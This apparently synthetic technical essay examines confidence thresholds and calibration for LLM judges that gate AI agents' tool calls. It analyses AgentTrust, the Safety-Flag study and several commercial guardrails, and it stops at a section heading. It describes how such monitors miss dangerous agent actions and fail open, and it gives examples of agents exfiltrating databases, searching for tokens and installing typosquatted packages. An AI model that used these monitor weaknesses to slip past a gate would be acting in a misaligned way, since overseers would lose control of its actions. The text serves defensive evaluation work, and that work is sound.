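# Replacing hand-set confidence thresholds for LLM judges in agent safety

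## Judges, confidence scores, thresholds and calibration

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as run shell commands, query databases, send web requests and install software. Some of these actions can cause irreversible damage, so developers put a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate checks each proposed action, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. Fixed rules can handle actions that are easy to recognise, such as a command that wipes a disk. Many gates use a second language model, called the judge, to assess actions whose danger depends on context.

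The judge's verdict usually comes with a confidence score, and the gate acts on the verdict only when that score clears a threshold, τ. Turan (2026) notes in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that developers of agent gates usually make such choices by intuition, and Yang's gate in *AgentTrust* (2026) needs a separate hand-set τ for each judge. The main alternatives to setting τ by hand are temperature scaling, which corrects the confidence scores, and conformal calibration, which uses labelled cases to pick a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen bound. How well either method can work depends on what the confidence score represents.

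### One action at the gate

Yang describes two database commands an agent might run when a user asks about recent customers. One uses SELECT to read a hundred rows. The other uses COPY to dump the whole users table and pipe it to a program that sends it to an outside server. Both go through the same tool, and banning the word COPY would not help much, because an export can take many other forms.

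The agent proposes the COPY command, and the gate holds it while the judge reads it in context. The judge returns "dangerous" with confidence 0.90. The gate blocks the export if τ is 0.8 but lets it run if τ is 0.95, because the confidence is then below the threshold. A gate with two thresholds could send cases that fall between them to a person.

A judge's confidence score of 0.90 can be produced in several ways. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on 14 models: asking the model to state its confidence, asking it the same question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer, and reading its token probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. None of the three was safe to rely on. GPT-4o picked the better of two answers about half the time, and its confidence differed from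 its accuracy by 39 to 47 percentage points on average, depending on the method. The 14 models date from 2024 and 2025 and compared answers, not agent actions, but the result is still a reason not to take 0.90 at face value.

The useful quantity for a gate is the probability p that the action is dangerous. A verdict of "dangerous" with confidence 0.90 gives p = 0.90, while a verdict of "harmless" with the same confidence gives p = 0.10.

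### Ten judged actions

The actions below resemble examples from Yang and from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the gate in the company's coding agent. The scores are invented, and each is a judge's value of p. Judges B and C appear later.

| Proposed action | Truth | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete remote code branches after a vague request to tidy up | dangerous | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
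| Copy the users table to an outside server | dangerous | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Read a stored secret to debug a failing service | harmless | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Search the machine for other access tokens | dangerous | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Upload a build file to the company's approved store | harmless | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Install a package whose name imitates a popular one | dangerous | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
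| Post anonymous metrics to the team's monitoring service | harmless | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Install a widely used package | harmless | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Read 100 rows to answer a user's question | harmless | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Run the code formatter | harmless | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Four of the ten actions are dangerous, so the base rate is 40%, far higher than a normal agent would produce. With judge A and τ = 0.5, the gate blocks the four highest-scoring actions. It misses one of the four dangerous actions, the fake package, so the miss rate is 25%. It also blocks one of the six harmless actions, the debugging read, so the false-alarm rate is 17%. Lowering τ to 0.25 removes the miss but doubles the false alarms.

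The same trade-off appears in real data from Anthropic's gate. Its fast first stage had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees and a miss rate of 6.6% on 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first stage flags, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions.

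Neither rate depends on how common dangerous actions are, but the share of blocks that are mistakes does. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, 10,000 actions would contain ten dangerous ones. A gate with the same rates as Anthropic's full pipeline would catch about eight of them and block about 40 harmless actions, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes.

AUC measures how well a judge ranks dangerous actions above harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the fraction of all dangerous-harmless pairs in which the dangerous action has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and judge A ranks 21 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

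Danger scores are calibrated if they match how often actions with those scores are dangerous, so about 80% of all actions that score 0.8 should turn out to be dangerous. Calibration can't be checked on a single action because it describes groups of actions. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Cases are sorted into groups with similar scores, and the ECE is the average gap between each group's average score and its observed frequency of dangerous actions, weighted by group size.

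$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share dangerous in group } b - \text{average score in group } b\,\bigr|$$

Splitting judge A's scores at 0.5 gives two groups. The upper four scores average 0.85, and three of those four cases are dangerous, a gap of 0.10. The lower six average 0.183, and one of those cases is dangerous, a gap of 0.017. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the ECE, here 0.05. Researchers normally use ten or fifteen groups, and the result depends on where they set the boundaries. Brom and Weigang (2026) add in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that groups with few cases push the ECE upwards.

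The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence score and the outcome, counting a dangerous action as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Calculating it doesn't require any grouping. A lower Brier score is better, and judge A's is 0.151.

### Good order, bad numbers

Judge B's scores are judge A's scores moved halfway towards 1. The order of the ten actions is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.875. But every score now exceeds 0.5, so a gate at τ = 0.5, which worked tolerably with judge A, blocks every action, including the code formatter. The average score is 0.725 against a base rate of 0.40, which gives an ECE of 0.325.

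Judge C has the opposite fault. It returns 0.40 for every action. Since 40% of the actions are dangerous, its ECE is exactly zero, but it is useless because any threshold blocks all ten actions or none. Its AUC is 0.5. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of a weather forecast that repeats the long-run average every day. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it can mislead here. Judge C has a better Brier score than judge B (0.240 against 0.270, where lower is better), although judge B is plainly more useful.

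Judge B is the one to keep because its scores can be corrected. Doubling each score and subtracting one turns judge B's scores back into judge A's, and an engineer could find that correction with enough labelled actions. Temperature scaling alone would not find it, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5. Judge C gives an export and a formatter the same score, so no correction can separate them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that any strictly increasing correction leaves the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC is no evidence that a judge's probabilities are usable.

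Confidence scores can rank decisions well and still be poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a security guardrail had decided correctly. On 13 datasets held out from training, the models kept a high AUC, but even the best-calibrated one had an ECE of 0.206. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no calibration measure because its method uses only the order of the scores. It states that anyone who needs probabilities must add a calibration stage and validate it separately.

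### From costs to a threshold

A gate needs good order to do anything useful. Calibration adds something else, a way to work out τ. Let a false alarm cost C_FA and a miss cost C_miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking an action with danger probability p is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when the first quantity is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives

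$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}$$

Elkan set out the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The gate should block an export that has a 5% chance of being theft, even though it is probably fine, because allowing it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, while blocking it has an expected loss of 0.95.

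With calibrated scores, the operator can calculate τ from the number of false alarms they consider as bad as one miss, instead of guessing it. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, similarly notes in a credit-scoring example that there is no need to tune the threshold if the model is calibrated and the data are representative. People must still choose the ratio of false alarms to misses, and they will disagree about it. But the choice is about exports and interruptions, so a security team can debate it without knowing anything about the judge, and it need not change when the judge does. The ratio can also differ by action. If a leak of customer records is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold for that kind of export drops to 1/101.

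For judge A, the rule's threshold of 1/21 blocks nine of the ten actions, including five false alarms, for a total loss of 5. A threshold of 0.25 would have reduced the loss to 2, but only because three actions that scored between 0.06 and 0.20 happened to be harmless, and ten cases are too few to show whether that would last. Brom and Weigang tested this kind of choice on models that return a probability for each option on a list. The threshold that just met a target accuracy on a calibration sample failed to maintain that accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations.

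The rule also fails when the probabilities are wrong. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a medical screening case in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. Patients whose true risk is 0.40 should get a positive result, but an overconfident model lowers their score to 0.229 and they get a negative one. For classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities, Elkan recommends finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. For judge B that score is 0.524, halfway between 0.048 and 1.

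Flores and colleagues point out that a single known threshold does not require calibration at every score, only that cases scored above the threshold are riskier than it and cases scored below are safer. For a safety gate with a threshold of 1/21, the difficulty is then telling a 3% risk from a 7% risk, and an ECE averaged over all scores reveals little about whether the judge can do that. Brom and Weigang found that correction with a single temperature failed in this region, the tail where an extreme cost ratio puts the threshold.

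Human review adds a third option to allowing or blocking an action, with its own loss, R. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows that two thresholds replace the single one if the reviewer never errs. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 20 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, the gate should allow actions whose probability of harm, p, is below 0.025, block those above 0.5 and send the rest to a person.

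Real reviewers often make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and 13.6% of them stopped it. The automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. With a reviewer that weak, the middle band in the calculation above disappears, because blocking has a lower expected loss than review for any p above about 0.03, and allowing has a lower expected loss than review for any p below about 0.18.

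A cost ratio also cannot make up for poor ranking. Turan scored 125 deliberately difficult agent actions with a language model and assigned costs of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval and 50 to letting through one that should never run. The lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything, because the gate could avoid all misses only with a false-alarm rate near 100%. Turan alone chose the costs and labelled the actions, and a milder ratio would have changed the result. The calculation still showed that the judge could not be trusted to decide these cases.

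### A new judge or a new agent

Calibration depends on both the judge and the stream of cases it scores; Afrin and Shihab stress that it is not a fixed property of the judge. "Changing provider" can therefore mean replacing the judge model, or keeping it and replacing the agent whose actions it judges. A company that buys its judge and agent from one supplier replaces both when it switches suppliers.

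Replacing the judge changes the scores given to the same actions. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which uses judges to compare the safety of language models, notes that recalibrating a judge shifts the level of its scores without changing the AUC. An old threshold τ can therefore fail on the new scale even if the new judge ranks actions just as well. Fixing this takes fairly little work because the labels describe the actions and remain valid, so the owner only has to run the new judge over the stored actions and refit the correction. However, a correction fitted to token probabilities may not be possible to refit with another provider. *CorrectGuard* notes that standard interfaces to language models generally do not expose token probabilities for arbitrary answers.

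When a judge is used on a new agent, the actions change, so the stored labels no longer represent the actions it scores. Sometimes only the base rate of dangerous actions differs, and Elkan derives an exact correction for that case. The corrected odds, p/(1 − p), equal the old odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. If a judge is calibrated on a test set where 40% of actions are dangerous and then used on an agent for which 1% are, a score of 0.50 corresponds to about a 1.5% probability of danger, and the threshold of 1/21 corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.77.

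The correction assumes that dangerous and harmless actions each look as they did before. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. The paper applied one frozen guardrail, a text classifier rather than a language-model judge, to the replies of two OpenAI models working as agents. The guardrail raised false alarms on 15 of 192 harmless replies (8%) from the first agent and 69 of 192 (36%) from the second. A different base rate cannot explain that gap, because the false-alarm rate counts only harmless cases. The second agent's harmless replies must have scored differently relative to the threshold, and measuring that difference requires labelled replies from that agent.

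## AgentTrust: a gate for agent actions with a threshold set by hand for each provider

AgentTrust is an open-source gate that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Its first version appeared in May 2026 and its second in June. Version 2 relies heavily on a language-model judge and acts on the judge's warnings only when its confidence is above a threshold τ, which the operator must set by hand for each provider's models. It performs well in its own tests, so it is a good case for examining how much of that performance comes from the threshold.

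### Rules first, then the judge

AgentTrust gives each action one of four verdicts, from least to most severe: allow, warn, review or block. A warning lets the action run but shows the operator a caution, while a review pauses it until a person decides.

AgentTrust first checks each action against a set of rules. Version 2 inherits 170 rules from version 1, along with a component that undoes common ways of disguising a shell command. In tests by Yang, the rules took about 2 milliseconds per action, while a call to a judge took more than a second. The rules can't distinguish a dangerous action from a harmless one that looks the same. For example, an agent debugging a service may run `kubectl get secret` to read a stored password, and a hijacked agent may run the same command to steal it.

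Actions that the rules do not settle go to the judge, which reads them in context and returns a verdict, a reason and a confidence. Under version 1's prompt, which Yang published in full, the model writes the confidence itself as a number between 0 and 1. The judge's verdict replaces the one from the rules only if it is more severe and the judge's confidence clears τ.

This gate can only suppress the judge's alarms. Raising τ removes some false alarms but also some correct ones. No value of τ can remove a false alarm raised by a rule, or catch a dangerous action that both the rules and the judge rated harmless.

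That is a problem on unfamiliar traffic, where the rules themselves raise many false alarms. Version 2 therefore has a second policy for such traffic, in which the judge's gated verdict replaces the one from the rules, and the rules become advisory. The design describes no automatic test for telling familiar traffic from unfamiliar, so the operator also has to choose which policy to use.

### Version 1 and its ungated judge

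Yang first tried the judge without a confidence gate. The judge, an open-weight model called DeepSeek-V3, reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked. AgentTrust then applied the more severe of the rules' verdict and the judge's, regardless of the judge's confidence.

On a set of 300 test actions, the second opinion cut the miss rate from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. On a broader set of 630 actions, misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3% and false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. Accuracy, the share of actions given the correct one of the four verdicts, fell from 95.0% to 88.0% on the first set and from 95.4% to 90.5% on the second.

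The label counts do not support Yang's explanation for the lower accuracy, which is that harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones and so the extra false alarms outweigh the avoided misses. The 630 set contains 188 harmless actions, 344 dangerous ones and 98 that deserve a warning. False alarms rose by only five, while correct verdicts fell by about 31. Because a second opinion could only make verdicts more severe, and never touched actions that the rules had already blocked, at least 26 of the lost verdicts must be warnings that the judge turned into reviews or blocks. The false-alarm and miss rates are better guides than accuracy on these sets, because accuracy depends heavily on where a judge draws the line between a warning and something stronger, which is partly a matter of taste.

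Yang also ran a small pilot that consulted the judge only when the rules had answered "warn" or "review". It kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the added false alarms. Version 2 presents its gate as the finished form of this idea, although the gate restricts the judge based on the judge's own confidence rather than the rules' answer.

When the judge is unreachable, version 1 returns "review" with a confidence of 0.3 so that a person looks at the action. If a gate treated this fallback like any other verdict, a τ above 0.3 would discard it, and an action that the rules allowed would run unreviewed.

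### Results on three test sets

Version 2's evaluation reuses both of version 1's test sets and adds a third. The 300 actions served as the development set for rules and thresholds. The 630 actions are the main test on familiar traffic. The 189 new actions represent unfamiliar traffic and include many attacks that closely resemble harmless work. A second person relabelled these 189 without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

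The evaluation covers three Anthropic models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model as a deliberately weak baseline. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, so it includes warnings that let the action run. A miss is a dangerous action that receives "allow" or "warn". The table's figures are percentages, and a column headed with a model's name gives the results for that judge alone. The best gated system used Opus 4.8 on the sets of 300 and 189 actions and Sonnet 4.6 on the set of 630.

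| Test set and measure | Rules alone | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek | Best gated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions: accuracy | 94.7 | 84.3 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 96.7 |
| 300 actions: false alarms | 2.3 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 300 actions: misses | 6.2 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 630 actions: accuracy | 95.4 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 76.2 | 87.1 | 98.3 |
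| 630 actions: false alarms | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 19.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 630 actions: misses | 6.1 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 189 unfamiliar actions: accuracy | 48.1 | 75.7 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 69.8 | 85.2 |
| 189 unfamiliar actions: false alarms | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 31.0 | 1.7 |
| 189 unfamiliar actions: misses | 52.9 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

On the 630 set, the rules alone are more accurate than any judge alone, and adding a gated Sonnet 4.6 to the rules improves accuracy further. It cut misses from 21 to 3 of the 344 dangerous actions and left false alarms at 4 of the 188 harmless ones. The combination works because the rules and Sonnet mostly miss different actions. Sonnet alone missed 27 dangerous actions, but it caught 18 of the 21 that the rules missed.

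The gated judge escalated none of the 184 harmless actions that the rules allowed, so the false-alarm count did not change. But with a sample this small, the true rate of such escalations could still be as high as about 1.6% (at 95% confidence). That would mean 16 needless interruptions per thousand harmless actions, and an agent can easily take a thousand actions in a day.

The rules also had an advantage on this set because Yang added some of them after seeing which of the 630 actions the system got wrong, then kept those actions in the test. For that reason, Yang explicitly declines in version 1 to call the result a test on unseen cases.

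The rules did far worse on the 189 unfamiliar actions. The published percentages imply that they flagged 13 of 58 harmless actions and missed 46 of 87 dangerous ones. An extra pack of handwritten rules for cloud systems raised accuracy from 48% to 56%, but it changed nothing for database queries, package installation or monitoring traffic. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all scored between 83.6% and 85.2%, a spread of three actions. Letting a judge only escalate the rules' verdicts gave about 78%, because the rules' false alarms remained, so letting the judge lead is the better policy here. The best gated result on this set matches that of Opus 4.8 with no gate in all three figures, so there is no sign that the gate helped.

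No judge blocked a harmless action on any of the three sets, so GPT-5.5's roughly 37 false alarms on the 630 set were all warnings or reviews. Version 2 treats this as a guarantee and supports it with a simulation of 45,000 actions that contained no such block. But the gate has no labels showing which actions are harmless at the time of the decision, so it cannot enforce the guarantee. The simulation also replayed stored verdicts on a small pool of test actions, so its 45,000 steps are much weaker evidence than 45,000 separate actions would be.

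### The hand-set threshold

The v2 paper acknowledges that the threshold τ differs by provider and has to be set by hand, then tuned again for each new model or provider. It leaves automatic calibration to future work. It also notes that real traffic has a different base rate and mix of actions from its test sets, and that real attackers adapt to the gate.

According to the AgentTrust paper, the providers differ because Claude judges are well calibrated and can use a loose gate, while the GPT judge escalates too readily on ambiguous actions and needs a tight one. The paper adds that in both cases confidence separates real catches from overreactions well enough for a single threshold τ per provider to work.

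That may be right, but the published results make it hard to check. They include no value of τ for any judge, no ECE or Brier score, and no curve showing how errors change as τ moves. A low false-alarm rate does not show that a judge is calibrated. Sonnet and Opus raised few false alarms on the 630 set but missed 8% to 10% of the dangerous actions. The claim about GPT models is also based on only one model.

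The evaluation also doesn't isolate the gate's effect, which would require testing the same rules and judge with and without a threshold. Version 1 used a DeepSeek judge without a gate. Version 2 used gated judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, with no gated results for DeepSeek, so the improvement between versions could come from the gate, the new judges, or both.

The gate can have made very little difference to false alarms for Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the headline result. On its own, Sonnet flagged only two of the 188 harmless actions in the 630 set. If the system had accepted all of Sonnet's escalations, false alarms would have risen from four to at most six, or 3.2% of the harmless actions.

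GPT-5.5 is a much better test, because its 37 false alarms gave the gate something to suppress. With the gate, the rules and GPT-5.5 together reached 97.5% accuracy on the 630 set. That leaves about 16 errors of any kind, so the gate must have removed at least 21 of the 37 false alarms. Accuracy was also higher than the 95.4% the rules reached alone, so the gate kept a useful number of real catches. This is decent evidence that GPT-5.5's confidence helps predict when it is wrong. The false-alarm and miss rates for this combination would show how well, but the results table lists only the best system on each set.

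### Where the thresholds came from

Picking the best system after seeing the test scores can inflate the reported score. The v2 paper names Opus 4.8 as the best judge for the 300 set and Sonnet 4.6 for the 630 set, so at least the choice of judge depended on test performance. This matters little on the 630 set, where the four gated judges scored between 97.5% and 98.3%, a difference of about five actions.

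Choosing τ on the test data would be more serious. The v2 paper describes the 300 set as the one used to set thresholds and the 630 set as unseen during gate calibration. But it also calls the listed results the "best operating point" for each set, which normally refers to a choice of threshold. Without the values of τ, readers cannot tell whether the same threshold applied to both sets. Yang had published a split of the 300 set into 204 development and 96 test actions, which could have provided a clean check, but the v2 paper reports results on all 300 together.

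If τ did come from the 300 set, its success with GPT-5.5 is surprising. On that set, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same false-alarm rate of 3.0%, or four harmless actions each, which would have given an operator little reason to set a tighter gate for GPT-5.5. The two models differed greatly only on the 630 set, where GPT-5.5's rate was 19.7% and Sonnet's was 1.1%.

The same figures cast doubt on using one threshold per provider. On the 630 set, GPT-5.5 raised many false alarms and DeepSeek very few (1.6%). On the 189 unfamiliar actions, the order reversed: the false-alarm rate was 6.9% for GPT-5.5 and 31.0% for DeepSeek. Someone who tuned both gates on the first set would have tightened the wrong one for the second. An operator who re-tunes only when switching providers would not notice the reversal.

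### Default thresholds in other products

Hand-set thresholds are also common in commercial guardrails. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* is a check in a gateway that routes requests to models from many providers. A judge model scores each request or reply from 0 to 100 against criteria that the user writes, and the gateway blocks anything below the threshold. The default threshold is 80 for every judge model, so an operator can switch to another company's judge and keep a threshold that doesn't suit the new one. If the call to the judge fails, LiteLLM lets the request or reply through.

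Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* is closer to AgentTrust, because one of its four judges scores each tool call before it runs. Half of the score depends on whether the call stays within the application's scope, and half on whether its arguments are safe. The user can select any model in the workspace as the judge and can change the pass threshold. The default threshold is between 70 and 75 and depends on which of the four judges is running, not on which model the user selects.

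Advice on adjusting a threshold may be confusing. Langdock's *Guardrails*, part of a tool for building AI workflows, stops a workflow when the judge's confidence in a violation exceeds the threshold. Its guide recommends starting at 0.7 and adjusting after false alarms or misses. The guide labels thresholds of 0.3 to 0.5 "lenient" and suggests them for avoiding false positives, but a lower threshold flags more content and so produces more false positives. The same page later gives the correct direction for adjusting the threshold.

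Some products don't use a threshold. In the beta feature described in Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the judge reports a confidence value, but any "flagged" verdict blocks the request regardless of that value. Operators have one fewer setting to choose, but if the judge flags too much, they can only rewrite its prompt or replace it.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* checks whether an agent's proposed tool calls fit the user's request. Whoever sets up the check must supply a judge model and a confidence threshold, and the example configuration uses GPT-4.1 mini with a threshold of 0.7. OpenAI tested four models on 1,486 attack cases and 97 harmless ones. GPT-4.1 mini had an AUC of 0.99, but it caught none of the attacks when the false-alarm rate was limited to 1%. At the same limit, GPT-5 caught 58% and the other two models caught none. One false alarm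 in 97 harmless cases exceeds 1%, so the limit allowed no false alarms. Each model that caught no attacks therefore scored at least one harmless case as high as its highest-scoring attack.

The same judge, GPT-4.1 mini, did better in an earlier OpenAI benchmark of 500 attacks and 500 harmless cases, all synthetic. It caught 98.6% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That test was more lenient, since it allowed five false alarms in the 500 harmless cases, but it also used different cases. Neither benchmark reports results for the example threshold of 0.7. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* lets users measure a guardrail's precision and recall on their own labelled cases, but they have to choose the threshold themselves from the results.

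## Safety-Flag: temperature scaling of safety moderators

AgentTrust needs a new τ for each provider because a confidence of 0.9 from one model does not mean the same as 0.9 from another. Temperature scaling corrects the scores using one fitted number per judge, so τ can stay the same. Hu (2026) tested this in *Safety-Flag* on language models that moderate content. None of the test items were agent actions, but a moderator, much like a gate's judge, reads something and decides whether to flag it.

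### Fitting one number

Temperature scaling works on log-odds. If a judge gives an action a danger probability p, its log-odds are z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. When the judge answers with one of two letters, z is the difference between the log probabilities of those two tokens. The method divides z by a positive number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability:

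$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which is the right correction for an overconfident judge. A T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1.

To find T, the operator needs past cases with labels and the judge's log-odds for each. The best T is the one with the lowest log loss:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln p_{T,i} + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_{T,i})\,\bigr]$$

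Here y is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for a harmless one. Log loss is high for confident mistakes. If a dangerous action gets a score of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, compared with 0.7 for a score of 0.5.

Suppose a judge gives 100 actions log-odds of 4, which is a score of 0.98, and 80 of them are dangerous. It gives another 100 actions log-odds of −4, a score of 0.02, and 20 of those are dangerous. The log loss is 0.82 before scaling. Temperature scaling lowers it to a minimum of 0.50 at T = 2.9, where the two scores become 0.80 and 0.20 and match the observed frequencies.

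That example is symmetric, which is why one number is enough. Platt scaling adds a second number, an intercept b:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The slope a scales the log-odds as 1/T does, and b shifts them all by the same amount. The shift matters for a judge like judge B in the ten-action example, which scored every action above 0.5. Changing the temperature leaves log-odds of zero at zero, so it cannot move a score across 0.5. The best temperature for judge B, about 3.1, lowers the top score from 0.98 to 0.78 and the code formatter's from 0.52 to 0.51, so a gate at τ = 0.5 still blocks every action.

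Platt scaling on the same ten actions gives a = 1.25 and b = −2.1. The formatter's score falls to 0.12, the average score falls to the base rate of 0.40, and the gate blocks four actions instead of ten. Ten cases are far too few for a real fit, but the two methods would differ in the same way with ten thousand.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Both methods apply a strictly increasing function to the scores (for Platt scaling, provided a is positive), so they preserve the order of any two scores, including ties. AUC depends only on how often a dangerous action scores higher than, lower than, or the same as a harmless one, so neither method can change it.

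A gate that blocks raw scores above τ blocks the same actions as a gate that blocks corrected scores above g(τ). An operator could therefore reach any combination of misses and false alarms that calibration offers by adjusting τ by hand. But calibration lets the operator derive the threshold from the relative harm of misses and false alarms, and keep it when the judge changes.

Human review is a partial exception, because a gate that sends its least confident verdicts to a person picks the scores closest to 0.5. Temperature scaling preserves the order of scores by closeness to 0.5, but Platt scaling changes it by adding an intercept. With judge B's raw scores, the reviewer would first see the code formatter, at 0.52. After Platt scaling, the reviewer would first see the search for other access tokens, at 0.51, which is a much better use of their time.

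### Six moderators, seven benchmarks

Hu drew about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public safety benchmarks. The items included harmful requests, disguised attacks, offensive dialogue, immoral acts and innocent questions that sound dangerous. Each model had to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also read the probabilities each model assigned to the two letters and rescaled them to sum to 1.

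The main comparison covers six general-purpose open-weight models, all small by current standards. Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the pooled items, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The false-alarm and miss rates below are percentages. The last column gives the ECE of the uncorrected confidence that each model stated in words.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | False alarms | Misses | ECE, stated confidence |
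|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 18.6 | 8.7 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 27.2 | 7.5 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 15.1 | 26.1 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 40.3 | 10.2 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 9.8 | 54.1 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 0.189 |

All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any of the models' labels. About 700 labelled items were enough to estimate T fairly precisely. Its standard deviation across the splits was 0.4 or less for five of the models and 1.2 for Llama.

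The spread of temperatures explains why one hand-set threshold doesn't suit every judge. Log-odds of 4 give a raw score of 0.98 for any model, but the corrected score is 0.81 for OLMo (T = 2.7) and 0.61 for Llama (T = 9). A threshold of τ = 0.9 on raw scores therefore corresponds to a corrected threshold of 0.69 for OLMo and 0.56 for Llama. The two Qwen models come from the same company and generation, yet their temperatures are 5.9 and 8.1, so temperature is specific to the model rather than the provider.

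Operators also need to store log probabilities instead of rounded scores. For Llama, a corrected score of 0.9 requires a raw score within three billionths of 1. A log that keeps three decimals would record that raw score as 1.000, the same as thousands of weaker cases.

Hu concludes that a deployment can obtain calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on held-out data. That holds if the data resemble the deployment, but a set in which half the items were harmful would not resemble what an agent gate sees. Elkan's base-rate correction adds a constant to the log-odds, and temperature scaling cannot do this because it only rescales them. If 1% of real cases are harmful, correcting from a 50% base rate subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds and lowers OLMo's 0.81 to 0.04. The reported ECE also does not test calibration at the extreme thresholds where Brom and Weigang found that a single temperature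 failed.

OLMo shows the risk of choosing a judge by its ECE. Before scaling, it tied for the best token-based calibration of the six judges, but it missed more than half of the harmful items.

### A judge that flags almost everything

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and 92% of the harmful ones. Since the set was balanced, only about 52% of the model's flags were correct. Temperature scaling can at best lower the scores of these flags towards 0.5, which is close to the share that were correct. It can't turn a false alarm into a pass at τ = 0.5. Even after scaling, Llama's ECE was 0.118, more than twice that of any other model.

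Adding an intercept could help, because much of the fault looks like a constant bias. When Hu swapped the letters so that (B) meant "flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%, while misses rose only from 0% to 3%. On WildGuard, which includes disguised attacks, both rates fell. Llama apparently favoured whichever option was labelled (A), and such a preference adds roughly the same amount to every item's log-odds, which Platt scaling can subtract. Averaging the log-odds over both letter orders would also cancel the bias without any labels, but would require a second call to the judge. Hu tested neither Platt scaling nor averaging, and an intercept would still be limited by how well Llama's scores separate harmful items from harmless ones.

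The swap had the opposite effect on OLMo. Its false-alarm rate on the benchmark of immoral acts rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. An operator who edits the judge's prompt should therefore refit the correction, even if the model stays the same.

### Models trained as guards

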